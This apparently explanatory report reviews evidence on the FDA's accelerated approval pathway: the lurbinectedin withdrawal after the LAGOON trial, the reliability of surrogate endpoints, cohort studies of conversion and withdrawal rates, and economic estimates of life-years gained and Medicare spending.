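The most recent case took six years to resolve. In June 2020, the FDA gave accelerated approval to the chemotherapy drug lurbinectedin (Zepzelca) for small cell lung cancer that had progressed after platinum-based chemotherapy. The evidence was a trial without a control group, in which tumours shrank in 35% of 105 patients.

The first confirmatory trial of the lung cancer drug lurbinectedin, Atlantis, found no survival benefit. FDAnews' *FDA Turns Down Withdrawal Petition for Lung Cancer Drug Approval* reports that a law firm petitioned the FDA in March 2021 to withdraw the approval, and the agency refused. According to Fierce Pharma's *In latest twist in Zepzelca saga, Jazz and PharmaMar lung cancer drug*, the FDA noted that Atlantis had used a lower dose than the approved one, in combination with another drug, and that patients still needed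 better treatments. Lurbinectedin stayed on sale while two more trials ran.

One of these, LAGOON, tested the approved dose. It randomly assigned 724 patients to three groups and measured overall survival. Jazz Pharmaceuticals (2026), which sells the drug in the United States, announced the results in June.

| | Lurbinectedin alone | Lower dose plus irinotecan | Control: topotecan or irinotecan |
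| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 240 | 242 | 242 |
| Median overall survival | 8.7 months | 10.9 months | 10.7 months |
| Hazard ratio for death against control (95% confidence interval) | 1.19 (0.96 to 1.48) | 0.90 (0.73 to 1.12) | |
| Severe side effects from treatment | 35% | 63% | 64% |

Jazz pointed out that LAGOON, unlike the original trial, included patients whose cancer had spread to the brain or spinal cord, and that the control group had done better than similar patients had in the past. Lurbinectedin alone did especially badly in patients with brain or spinal disease, who lived a median of 7.1 months, against 10.3 in the control group. But it had no advantage in the other patients either, at 9.6 months against 10.7. The control group's better results are also a weak defence of the drug, because they show how much a comparison with past patients can mislead.

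The FDA withdrew the indication on 30 September 2026, after Jazz announced that it would request the withdrawal (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). Lurbinectedin still has the regular approval it received in October 2025 as maintenance treatment, in combination with the checkpoint inhibitor atezolizumab, for patients whose disease had not progressed after initial treatment. In the trial behind that approval, IMforte, the combination reduced the risk of death by 27% compared with atezolizumab alone. Median survival was 13.2 months against 10.6 (pharmaphorum, 2025, *ASCO 25*). The same drug can therefore prolong life at one stage of a disease but not at another.

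### Could the trials have missed a real benefit?

Defenders of a drug that fails its confirmatory trial often argue that the trial failed to detect the benefit. Patients in the control group may have switched to the new drug (crossover), or the trial may have been too small.

IRIS shows how much of a treatment's effect crossover can hide. Hammer and colleagues also faced crossover. In their trial, 28% of the patients without indinavir stopped their assigned treatment early, compared with 12% of those with it, and some left to seek protease inhibitors. The researchers expected this to narrow the difference between the groups, but indinavir's benefit was still large enough to detect.

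Crossover makes two groups more alike, so it can shrink a benefit but wouldn't normally turn one into harm. It can't explain CAST, where more patients died on the drugs. It is also a poor explanation for the result of lurbinectedin alone in LAGOON, where the confidence interval includes at most a 4% reduction in the death rate. Lurbinectedin with irinotecan might have a worthwhile effect that the trial was too small to confirm, but that combination was not the approved treatment.

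Concorde is less clear, because 418 of the 872 people in the deferred group started zidovudine at some point. For many of them this was planned, since the trial compared early with late treatment. Their treatment may still have hidden some benefit of the drug. But the CD4 count was still a poor surrogate, because the gap in CD4 counts between the groups persisted despite the switching and did not predict survival.

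The objection is strongest for bevacizumab. For two groups of equal size, the number of deaths a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect on survival is roughly:

deaths needed = 31 / (ln HR)²

where HR is the true hazard ratio and ln is the natural logarithm. A ratio of 0.7 requires about 250 deaths. Now suppose that bevacizumab delays progression by three months and that patients then live exactly as long after progression as they would have without it. Median survival would rise from about 26 months to 29, a hazard ratio of about 0.9, and a trial would need some 2,800 deaths to detect it. Even the three trials together had only 2,447 patients. AVADO and RIBBON-1 also let patients in the control groups take bevacizumab after progression.

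The pooled hazard ratio for death was 0.97 (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.08), so a survival gain of two or three months remains possible, but a much larger one is unlikely. Whether to keep the approval then depended on who should bear the burden of proof. Accelerated approval places it on the company, and Genentech had not met it.

### Why some surrogates held up

Kaltenboeck and colleagues asked 15 people, from drug companies, insurers, patient groups and other organisations, what predicts success after accelerated approval. Respondents said a large effect on the surrogate was a good sign and a small one was a bad sign. The HIV trials fit this pattern. Early zidovudine produced a gap of 29 CD4 cells, while adding indinavir produced a gap of 73 within 24 weeks and cut the average viral load to roughly one six-hundredth of its starting level.

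A large effect can also make up for the lack of a control group. Imatinib and lurbinectedin were both approved without one. In chronic myeloid leukaemia, cells with the abnormal chromosome rarely disappear without treatment, and interferon cleared them in few patients, so when they disappeared in many patients taking imatinib, the drug was probably the cause. Older chemotherapy also shrinks small cell lung tumours, so it was hard to tell from lurbinectedin's 35% response rate whether it was any better.

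In CAST, however, more patients died on the drugs than on placebo, even though the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in every patient who entered the comparison. A strong effect on the surrogate makes the intended benefit more likely but doesn't rule out unintended harm, which Fleming and DeMets consider the most plausible explanation for most surrogate failures. Toxicity does not explain every case. In LAGOON, lurbinectedin given alone caused far fewer severe side effects than the control drugs, but it seems to have failed because it worked no better against the cancer.

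Knowing the mechanism helped most when the drug blocked something the disease depends on. Leukaemia cells need the protein that imatinib blocks, and HIV cannot produce mature virus without the enzyme that indinavir blocks. But the case for suppressing extra heartbeats had also sounded convincing, and the investigators could not explain the deaths even after the trial.

A plausible mechanism can also lead researchers to reject a drug that works. Fleming and DeMets describe a trial of interferon gamma in children with chronic granulomatous disease, whose immune cells engulf bacteria but can't kill them. Researchers expected the drug to restore the killing, and at first planned a short trial that would measure only that. Before the trial began, they redesigned it to count serious infections. The drug cut these by 70% but had no detectable effect on the surrogates, so the original design would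 have led them to discard the drug.

How ill the patients were may have mattered as much as the mechanism. CAST and Concorde both tested drugs in people with few or no symptoms, although doctors had first used those drugs in severely ill patients. Zidovudine had clearly saved lives in people with AIDS. In an early trial, 19 patients on placebo died, compared with one on the drug. In Concorde, 94% of the people who waited to start treatment were still alive after three years, so early treatment could do little to improve survival but had plenty of time to cause side effects.

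## Cohort studies: how many accelerated approvals were confirmed

Bevacizumab, imatinib and the other drugs above are well known because their trials had striking results, so they are a poor guide to how often accelerated approval turns out well. Cohort studies are a better guide because researchers list every approval from a given period and look up what happened to each.

Beakes-Read and colleagues, at Amgen, compiled the broadest cohort from FDA records. It covers all 278 accelerated approvals from December 1992 to December 2021, across all diseases. They counted conversion to regular approval as success. By the end of 2021, the FDA had converted 139 approvals (50%), companies or the agency had withdrawn 32 (12%), and 107 (38%) were still pending.

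The conversion rate is low mainly because so many of the approvals were recent.

| Period of approval | Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Pending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 to 2001 | 52 | 44 (85%) | 6 (12%) | 2 (4%) |
| 2002 to 2011 | 59 | 44 (75%) | 12 (20%) | 3 (5%) |
| 2012 to 2021 | 167 | 51 (31%) | 14 (8%) | 102 (61%) |

The FDA converted 88 of the 111 accelerated approvals from the first two decades (79%) to regular approval, and only five remain open. The rate for the last decade may turn out lower. Infectious diseases accounted for 65% of approvals in the first decade, while cancer accounted for 83% in the last, and surrogate endpoints for cancer have predicted clinical benefit less reliably than viral load has for HIV. Any system of provisional use that grows quickly, including one for AI-generated discoveries, will have a large share of unsettled cases for years,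 whether or not it works.

Beakes-Read and colleagues conclude that benefit is confirmed in "a vast majority of cases". That is true of the settled cases, 81% of which ended in conversion, but not of all 278 cases. They also assume that a converted drug has been shown to help patients, an assumption that other researchers have tested.

### Not shown to help, or shown not to help?

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, used a stricter test, asking whether a drug had improved overall survival or quality of life. They found 129 cancer indications with accelerated approval from 2013 to 2023 and applied the test to the 46 from 2013 to 2017, which had more than five years of follow-up.

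Of the 46, the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, ten (22%) were off the market, and seven (15%) were still pending after a median of 6.3 years. Only 20 (43%) had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life. According to Inside Precision Medicine, seven of the 29 converted drugs improved both survival and quality of life, seven improved survival alone, six improved quality of life alone, and nine improved neither. So 14 of the 46 (30%) had been shown to lengthen life.

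OncLive notes that the result may be an overestimate because the researchers used published data for seven drugs whose confirmatory trials were unfinished. This probably made little difference, since all 20 successes were among the converted indications.

The evidence on the other 26 varies, and some of them may work. Seven had unfinished trials, so their benefit was still unknown. The nine that gained regular approval without showing a benefit in survival or quality of life may have had trials that were too small or too short to detect one. Many trials never measure quality of life. In a larger cohort, described below, only 35 of 102 confirmatory trials reported it, and 14 of those found an improvement.

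Even the withdrawals don't all reflect negative trials. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) reports the reasons for 31 withdrawals of cancer indications. Twelve were for lack of benefit, ten were for concerns about safety, efficacy or both, and nine had no confirmatory data. Advisory Board (2024) wrote that 19 of Liu and colleagues' 46 indications had "failed to show improvement", which matches that group's ten withdrawals plus its nine conversions without a shown benefit. The phrase is accurate, but readers may take it to mean that trials had ruled out a benefit in all 19.

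Ruling out a worthwhile benefit takes a large trial. LAGOON came close to doing so for lurbinectedin alone, but the pooled bevacizumab trials did not. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* counts unknown results separately from those with no evidence of longer survival. Of 90 cancer indications from 2012 to 2020, 27 had evidence of longer survival, 30 had no evidence of it, and 33 were unknown.

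Still, "not shown to help" is a bad result for a drug that has been on sale for six years. The company accepted a duty to find out whether it helps, and patients have meanwhile had the side effects. A doctor choosing a treatment can't assume that the missing evidence would have been favourable.

### Converting on another surrogate

Nine drugs could gain regular approval without a benefit in survival or quality of life because the confirmatory trial may itself measure a surrogate. Liu and colleagues looked at the basis for all 48 conversions among their 129 indications:

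- overall survival: 19 (40%)
- progression-free survival or a similar measure: 21 (44%)
- response rate, with or without the duration of response: 7 (15%)
- approval despite a negative confirmatory trial: 1 (2%)

According to Inside Precision Medicine, none of the 28 conversions to regular approval from 2013 to 2020 were based on response rate, but seven of the 19 from 2021 to 2023 were. In these cases, a drug could enter the market because it shrank tumours and then earn regular approval because it shrank them in more patients or for longer.

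The group of patients often changes too. In 30 of the 48 conversions, the regular approval covered a different indication from the original one. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, from the American Association for Cancer Research, reports that 38% of conversions were for an earlier stage of treatment for the same cancer, 17% were for a broader group and 6% were for a narrower one. Testing a promising drug in earlier disease can help more people, but as with lurbinectedin, a good result in new patients can leave open whether the drug helps the patients it was first approved for.

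In 2018, FDA staff published a review of 25 years of accelerated cancer approvals, which *Accelerated Approval*, from the trade publisher Citeline, described as a reply to critics of the agency's use of surrogates and limited safety data. The staff reported that more than half of the indications had confirmed clinical benefit, and that for new drugs the safety data came from twice as many patients, on average, as the efficacy data. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* reports that, of the 93 indications in the review approved up to May 2017, 55% had met their requirements and 5% had been withdrawn because efficacy was unproven.

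The larger safety databases are a fair answer to worries about toxicity. The 55% figure is less persuasive because it uses the FDA's own definition of benefit, which the critics object to.

The trials that the FDA demands are a stronger defence. Its public list, *Ongoing*, sets out the conditions for each open cancer approval. For sonrotoclax, a lymphoma drug approved in May 2026, the confirmatory trial must use progression-free survival as its main endpoint and include overall survival among the secondary ones. This lets the FDA decide sooner and still see survival data, which might reveal the kind of harm seen with venetoclax in the BELLINI trial. For dordaviprone, which treats an often rapidly fatal brain tumour, the main endpoint must be overall survival.

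Edward Cliff, one of the agency's critics, takes a similar view. He told the American Association for Cancer Research that trials should emphasise survival in highly lethal cancers. In less aggressive ones, where later treatments can affect survival, he would add good quality-of-life data to the other endpoints. The two sides therefore disagree less about progression-free survival than the headline figures suggest.

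They are further apart on response rate. The FDA's list includes zenocutuzumab, a drug for pancreatic cancers with a rare gene fusion. Its required trial needs only 50 patients with at least 12 months of follow-up, and measures how many patients' tumours shrink and for how long. A randomised trial might be impractical in so rare a cancer. But adding patients only makes the estimate of the response rate more precise, and doesn't show how much a response benefits them. Liu and colleagues note that the FDA has warned against granting regular approval on response rate without further information that matters to patients.

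Cliff argues that the FDA also gives up much of its leverage when it converts an accelerated approval to regular approval, because it becomes harder to get further trials finished or a drug withdrawn. A survival trial is mostly a commercial risk for a company that already has regular approval.

### Slow confirmation as a warning sign

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers 166 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 (61%) to full approval. Another 30 (18%) had been withdrawn, and 34 (20%) were pending. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years.

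Drugs that improved survival or quality of life tended to convert to regular approval sooner. Those with a survival benefit took a median of 2.15 years, compared with 3.70 years for the rest. Those that improved quality of life took a median of 2.29 years, compared with 4.22 years for the rest. The researchers conclude that patients and oncologists should be cautious when a drug's confirmatory trial is late.

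Part of this link comes from how trials work. A large benefit shows up early and can lead a monitoring board to stop the trial, as happened with indinavir. In a slow-growing cancer, deaths take longer to accumulate, so the trial runs longer and a survival gain is harder to show even if the drug works. A delay can therefore reflect either a weak drug or a slow disease. Conversion times also overlapped, with a quarter of the drugs that had a survival benefit taking more than 3.38 years to convert and a quarter of the others taking less than 2.33.

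Starting the confirmatory trial early made the largest difference. Indications whose trial was already under way when they received accelerated approval took a median of 2.78 years to convert to regular approval, compared with 5.59 years for the others. This supports the 2022 reform that lets the FDA require an early start, though companies may also have started trials sooner for drugs they had more confidence in.

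### Which approvals end in withdrawal

In their separate study of withdrawals, Tibau and colleagues looked for warning signs visible on the day of accelerated approval. They examined 133 cancer indications with a final outcome, of which 102 had been converted to regular approval and 31 had been withdrawn.

One possible sign was the drug's score on the European Society for Medical Oncology's scale of clinical benefit, which weighs treatment effect, side effects and quality of life. Another was Breakthrough Therapy designation, which the FDA gives to drugs whose early results suggest a substantial improvement over existing treatment. The researchers also examined genome-targeted drugs, which doctors prescribe based on a genetic test.

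Both studies had the same 102 converted indications, so subtracting the counts in one from the totals in the other gives the withdrawal rates below. The researchers calculated the odds ratios, which adjust for other factors. A ratio above 1 means withdrawal was more likely.

| Feature at accelerated approval | Withdrawn, with the feature | Withdrawn, without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
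| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low score for clinical benefit | 24 of 86 (28%) | 5 of 44 (11%) | 4.63 (1.50 to 14.33) |
| Breakthrough Therapy designation | 9 of 46 (20%) | 15 of 37 (41%) | 0.26 (0.10 to 0.75) |
| Genome-targeted drug | 4 of 41 (10%) | 27 of 92 (29%) | 0.26 (0.08 to 0.80) |
| Confirmatory trial under way | 19 of 100 (19%) | 12 of 33 (36%) | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.81) |

The result for trials under way lost statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. All four estimates are rough because there were only 31 withdrawals. The benefit scores also involve judgement, since the two people who rated each trial initially disagreed in a quarter of cases.

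The pattern nevertheless fits the randomised trials, in which a large early effect and a well-understood mechanism were both good signs. A regulator could use such features to decide which candidates deserve early access, but not to skip the confirmatory trial. The FDA still converted 72% of the low-scoring drugs to regular approval, and one in ten genome-targeted drugs was still withdrawn.

### Outside cancer

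Outside cancer, the record looks better in an older cohort, though it is less settled in a newer one. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* followed 57 indications from 1992 to 2018. The FDA converted three quarters of them to full approval, and the pathway brought the drugs to market about 4.5 years earlier. But one in five confirmatory trials did not meet the agency's requirements, and one indication stayed on the market for 136 months before it was withdrawn for lack of evidence that it worked. Many drugs also received boxed warnings, the FDA's most serious kind, after they went on sale.

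*Most nononcology accelerated approval pivotal trials use surrogate endpoints* (Craven, 2025) describes the newer cohort, which comes from a 2025 research letter by Liu and others. It covers 50 products approved from 2013 to 2024 for 26 diseases, including 12 vaccines and 11 drugs for neurological diseases. The FDA had converted 19 (38%) to traditional approval, three (6%) had been withdrawn, and 28 (56%) were still pending.

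Most of the gap between 75% and 38% is probably because many confirmatory trials were not due yet. The pending products had been on the market for a median of 3.70 years, while companies had typically planned to submit their trials after 4.64 years.

Conversion to full approval was no better evidence of clinical benefit for these drugs than for cancer drugs. Ten of the 19 conversions were based on surrogate endpoints, and in seven cases the confirmatory trial used the same endpoint as the trial that supported the accelerated approval.

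### Has confirmation become faster or slower?

Liu and colleagues found that conversion had slowed, while *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (Jenei, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) found that it had sped up. Both teams found that withdrawal had become much faster, and Beakes-Read and colleagues' figures agree with Jenei's.

| Study | Approvals compared | Years to conversion | Years to withdrawal |
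| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Cancer, 2013 and 2017 | 1.6, rising to 3.6 | 9.9, falling to 3.6 |
| Jenei and colleagues | Cancer, 1992–2013 and 2014–2024 | 4.3, falling to 2.3 | 9.5, falling to 3.2 |
| Beakes-Read and colleagues | All diseases, 2002–2011 and 2012–2021 | 4.1, falling to 2.3 | 9.7, falling to 3.5 |

The studies compare different periods, so both findings on conversion could be true. Liu's team compared two single years within the last decade, and Jenei's team compared two long eras. Conversion could have sped up between the eras and then slowed after an unusually quick 2013.

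Each year also includes very few drugs. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, a study of new drugs with accelerated approval, found only two from 2013. The FDA's list of withdrawn cancer indications has one from that year, ibrutinib for mantle cell lymphoma. That indication was on the market for nine and a half years, so Liu's starting figure of 9.9 years for withdrawals appears to be based on a single case.

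Incomplete follow-up distorts the comparison between eras. Suppose ten drugs take one, two, three and so on up to ten years to convert, a median of 5.5 years. Researchers who check after four years will see only the four fastest, with a median of 2.5 years, and may think the process has sped up. Beakes-Read and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for the last decade will change as more approvals convert. With 102 of that decade's 167 approvals still pending, it could rise a good deal.

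The same problem affects the withdrawal times. Sorting the FDA's list by approval date gives median withdrawal times of 9.5 and 3.3 years for the two eras, almost exactly what Jenei and colleagues found. This suggests that their medians cover only indications already withdrawn. An indication approved in 2018 could not have taken 9.5 years to be withdrawn by 2024.

It is fairer to count withdrawals within a fixed time of approval. Of the eight listed indications approved before 2013, two left the market within four years, compared with 15 of the 23 approved since. The number of approvals also grew, but proportionally much less. The FDA's 2018 review and Liu's counts together imply at least 47 cancer approvals before 2013 and 129 from then until 2023. Withdrawal does seem to have become faster, even if the medians exaggerate the change.

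Withdrawal can still take years. *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (Healio, 2025) describes a study of four withdrawn cancer indications. The first negative trial results came 12 to 113 months after accelerated approval, and withdrawal followed 1 to 47 months after that. When Liu's study came out, an FDA spokesperson told reporters that new powers from Congress would let the agency withdraw drugs "more quickly", according to Medical Xpress (2024).

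The evidence doesn't settle whether conversion has become faster or slower. Liu found slower conversion among the 2017 approvals, and short follow-up can't explain that result because it would have made them look faster. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that the slowdown is likely due to companies planning longer trials. Between 2013 and 2017, the expected time from accelerated approval to trial completion grew by 1.1 years. But a trend drawn from so few drugs could easily reverse with more data. Anyone who monitors provisional use of AI-generated discoveries could avoid this ambiguity by reporting the share of all cases, including those still pending, that were settled within a fixed number of years.

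### Regular approval directly on a surrogate

All these cohorts leave out drugs whose makers were never required to confirm their benefit. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports on a July 2026 study by Brian Shkabari and colleagues of 385 adult cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2025. Just over a quarter were accelerated. Most of the rest were regular approvals based on surrogate endpoints, often to extend an existing drug to new patients.

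The evidence behind cancer approvals of both kinds has also changed. Between 2006–2010 and 2021–2025:

- approvals based on overall survival fell from 40% to 18.7%
- approvals based on response rate rose from 10% to 42.6%
- approvals based on trials without a control group rose from 12.9% to 37.2%

Shkabari and colleagues object that regular approval based on a surrogate "removes the safety net of confirmatory trials". CAST had already shown this danger with drugs with regular approval.

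Some of these approvals may be justified, since some surrogates are validated and 231 of the 385 approvals were for new uses of drugs whose side effects doctors already knew. But too few surrogates for solid tumours are well supported for validation to explain such a broad trend. The shift is also smaller among new drugs. The FDA's cancer centre counted 17 in 2025, of which nine received regular approval and eight received accelerated approval.

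This weakens the usual contrast between strict regular approval and lax accelerated approval. Given the same surrogate evidence, accelerated approval is more cautious than regular approval, because it still requires someone to find out whether the drug helps.

### The cohorts side by side

Percentages in the table are shares of all approvals in the sample, including pending ones, and may not add up to 100 because of rounding. The two studies by Tibau and colleagues cover almost the same drugs, so they are not independent evidence.

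| Study | Sample | Follow-up | Converted | Withdrawn | Pending | Evidence of direct benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beakes-Read and colleagues | 278 approvals, all diseases, 1992–2021 | To December 2021 | 50% | 12% | 38% | Not assessed separately |
| FDA staff review | 93 cancer indications, 1992–2017 | Published in 2018 | 55% | 5% | About 40% | Not assessed separately |
| Liu and colleagues, cancer | 46 indications, 2013–2017 | More than five years | 63% | 22% | 15% | 43% improved survival or quality of life |
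| *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* | 90 cancer indications, 2012–2020 | Varied with approval date | 57% | 18% | 26% | 30% improved survival; 37% unknown |
| Tibau and colleagues, timing | 166 cancer indications, 1992–2022 | To August 2024 | 61% | 18% | 20% | 34 of 102 converted indications improved survival |
| Tibau and colleagues, withdrawals | 167 cancer indications, 1992–2022 | To August 2024 | 61% | 19% | 20% | Not assessed |
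| *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* | 57 non-cancer indications, 1992–2018 | Up to 26 years | About 75% | One for lack of efficacy | Most of the rest | Not assessed separately |
| Liu and others, in Craven | 50 non-cancer products, 2013–2024 | Median 3.7 years for pending products | 38% | 6% | 56% | 9 of 19 conversions rested on clinical endpoints |

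## Economic evaluations: what early access gained and cost

Cohort studies count each approval once, whether a few hundred people took the drug or tens of thousands, and whether it added weeks or years to their lives, so they can't show whether the successes outweighed the failures. To judge that, researchers have to estimate how many people took each drug while its benefit was unconfirmed, how much longer those people lived as a result, and what the treatment cost.

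*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, which Huseyin Naci and colleagues published in December 2025, is probably the most thorough economic evaluation of early access. It covers 90 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020, and the patients who took these drugs under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over.

### How much longer patients lived

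Early access lasts from accelerated approval until the drug is converted to regular approval or withdrawn. Naci and colleagues counted it only through the end of 2020, and assumed that without accelerated approval, patients in this period would have received the control treatment from the drug's trial.

Public data show how many Medicare patients took each drug, but not for which disease, so the researchers estimated that from one large insurer's claims. For the lymphoma drug brentuximab vedotin, Medicare's traditional programme recorded 645 users in 2013. The programme covered 72% of Medicare patients, which implies about 896 users in all. In the insurer's claims, 85% of users were new to the drug, and half of those took it for the indication with accelerated approval. The researchers therefore estimated that 381 Medicare patients started the drug for that indication.

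They then took median survival from each drug's trials and assumed a constant death rate. If the median is m months, the share of patients still alive after t months is:

share alive = 2^(−t/m)

Suppose a drug raises median survival from 12 months to 18. In the model's survival curves, 40% of patients are alive after two years instead of 25%. The model adds up the extra months of life for each month's new patients, through December 2022. It uses a similar curve for progression-free survival to estimate how long patients stayed on treatment, and therefore how much Medicare paid.

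By this method, 178,708 patients gained 76,164 years of life, or about five months each. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or $263,371 per life-year. American evaluators commonly consider $100,000 to $150,000 an acceptable price for a year of life in good health. The results varied widely by cancer type.

| Cancer | Patients | Life-years gained | Extra Medicare spending | Spending per life-year |
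| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melanoma | 21,695 | 34,965 | $0.9 billion | $25,947 |
| Lung | 30,501 | 22,286 | $2.0 billion | About $90,000 |
| Multiple myeloma | 19,455 | 8,159 | $3.1 billion | About $380,000 |
| Breast | 31,245 | 1,648 | $7.4 billion | $4.5 million |

Melanoma patients gained more than a year and a half on average from early access, while breast cancer patients gained less than three weeks. Early access to lymphoma drugs cost an extra $2.8 billion and may, on balance, have shortened patients' lives.

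Three of the 90 approvals produced 52,107 of the life-years, or 68.4%. They were nivolumab for melanoma, pembrolizumab for non-small cell lung cancer, and pemetrexed combined with pembrolizumab and carboplatin for one form of that cancer. All three treatments include a checkpoint inhibitor, so most of the benefit came from a single scientific advance.

Without those three approvals, 24,057 life-years remain, spread over the other 87. All the melanoma and lung cancer drugs account for about $2.9 billion of the extra spending, so these 87 must have cost at least $17 billion, or more than $700,000 per life-year. The case for early access in this period therefore depends on a few large successes. This doesn't mean the FDA should have approved only those three, since nobody knew in advance which they would be. Of the 90 indications, 41 did not extend patients' lives, 35 extended them by up to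 half a year, ten extended them by half a year or more, and four shortened them.

### Where the money went

About 17% of the patients (30,374) took drugs for indications that companies or the FDA later withdrew, at an extra cost of $2.9 billion. Another measure, which counts patients who took drugs for indications that had shown no survival benefit in trials, gives 48% (86,085) and an extra cost of $11.9 billion. Most of the $11.9 billion must have gone to indications that were never withdrawn, so even immediate withdrawals would have saved Medicare only a small part of it.

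By 2020, patients on drugs without a survival benefit outnumbered those on drugs with one by almost two to one. Naci and colleagues suggest that weaker evidence at approval or slower trials may explain a related trend, the growing number of patients on drugs that were later withdrawn. But part of the imbalance may come from how the study defines early access. It stops counting a drug's patients once the FDA converts the drug to regular approval, and drugs with a survival benefit tend to convert sooner. Breast cancer indications with a survival benefit took an average of 16.3 months to convert or leave the market, compared with 36.4 months for the others, so patients on the others were counted over a period more than twice as long.

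The scheme's value therefore depends partly on how quickly confirmatory trials finish. When the researchers capped early access at 17 months, the median length of such a trial, the cost fell to $178,728 per life-year.

An earlier study, *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, followed the money past conversion. Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, spent $67.9 billion from 2012 to 2020 on 37 drugs that had first entered the market through accelerated approval:

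- $5.8 billion on drugs that the FDA had not converted by the end of 2020
- $11.1 billion on the other drugs before conversion
- $51.0 billion on those drugs after conversion

These totals include later uses of the same drugs and don't subtract the cost of the alternatives, so they aren't comparable with the $20.1 billion. Three quarters of the spending came after the FDA had accepted a drug's benefit as confirmed, and 59% of it went on drugs whose confirmatory trials had tested only surrogates. For public budgets, the standard of proof at conversion may matter more than the decision to allow early sales.

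### What the survival model leaves out

Naci and colleagues made some choices that make accelerated approval look better. They counted a survival gain even when it was too small to rule out chance. Nivolumab had three accelerated approvals for melanoma, and when the claims data did not show which one applied, the researchers assigned all the use to the one with the largest gain. They left out the harm from side effects, which may be greater in older patients, and the cost of tests, monitoring and hospital care.

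Other choices in the model make early access look worse. The model stops at the end of 2022, when some patients were still alive. It also assumes a constant death rate, while checkpoint inhibitors keep a minority of patients alive for many years, so the model may understate the benefit of the drugs that mattered most. If a drug had been tested only without a control group, the researchers assumed it didn't extend survival. In the main analysis, they also assumed that patients would have had no other treatment, so the drug's whole price counted as extra spending. The confidence interval of 71,520 to 80,658 life-years leaves out the uncertainty from most of these choices, so it makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

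The researchers also left out quality of life. They argue that such gains are rare, citing a finding that fewer than 5% of cancer drugs approved from 2000 to 2020 improved it. But Liu and colleagues found an improvement in 13 of the 46 accelerated approvals they studied, so the omission could matter for drugs that relieve symptoms without prolonging life.

The $20.1 billion is also a cost to Medicare rather than to society as a whole. Much of it is income for drug companies, and some of the drugs may exist because companies expected that income. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that accelerated approval lets small biotechnology companies earn revenue sooner and is now used for treatments that might not otherwise be developed.

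### The estimate of 263,000 life-years

Defenders of accelerated approval often cite a higher figure, about 263,000 life-years gained among 911,000 patients. (The similarity to the $263,371 above is a coincidence.) The estimate comes from a 2024 study led by Ágnes Benedict of the research company Evidera. The drug company Johnson & Johnson paid for the study and worked on it with Evidera, according to Johnson & Johnson's *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*.

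| | Naci and colleagues | Johnson & Johnson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerated approvals from | 2012 to 2020 | 2006 to 2021 |
| Treatments in the estimate | 90 indications | 69 products |
| Patients covered | Medicare only | All US patients |
| Number of patients | 178,708 | About 911,000 |
| Life-years gained | 76,164 | About 263,000 |
| Average gain per patient | 0.43 years | 0.29 years |

The industry estimate is lower per patient, but its total is larger because it counts five times as many people. Medicare covers just over half of Americans who receive a cancer diagnosis, so extending the Medicare estimate to all patients might roughly double it, to about 150,000. *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* (2024) reports that the industry study's scenarios ranged from 148,000 to 368,000. The industry study also covers six more years of approvals, which could explain much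 of the remaining gap.

Naci and colleagues object that the industry study excluded 47% of eligible indications, relied on a proprietary database for patient numbers and accepted survival evidence from non-randomised studies. The first objection is weaker than it seems, because indications with no survival data add nothing to either total, since Naci's team assumed no gain for them. Excluding them hides how many people took drugs of unknown value, but it inflates the total only if those drugs shortened lives.

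The last objection is more serious, as the results for blood cancers show. Doherty, Martin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Johnson & Johnson study, used much the same method in *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in hematology*. They estimated that two indications for Hodgkin lymphoma gave 8,816 patients 36,005 extra years, or about four years per patient. Naci's team found no net gain from lymphoma drugs. Part of the reason may be that Hodgkin lymphoma often affects young adults, whom Medicare seldom covers. But the gap probably also reflects how each team treated drugs that had no randomised trial. The lurbinectedin case makes it hard to accept a comparison with past patients without good reason, though assuming no benefit is also a guess.

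Two estimates of the life-years gained through early access are harder to reconcile. *Clinical Benefits of the Accelerated Approval Program in Oncology* attributes nearly 160,000 life-years to early access in breast cancer alone, 55% of them among people with commercial insurance or Medicaid. That would leave roughly 70,000 for everyone else, mainly Medicare patients, compared with 1,648 in Naci's study. Differences in the years covered seem unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

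*The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs*, a commentary from the National Pharmaceutical Council, a research group funded by drug companies, makes the fair point that cohort studies give each drug a yes-or-no verdict and ignore how many patients took it. Naci and colleagues' data support this: only 30% of their indications had evidence of longer survival, but 45% of patients took a drug for one of them. Both main estimates also start too late to include the early HIV drugs or imatinib's first approval, which may be the pathway's greatest successes. Both estimates indicate that early access to cancer drugs prolonged life overall, but the size of the gain is still in dispute, as is whether the money could have bought more health elsewhere.

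### What delay costs

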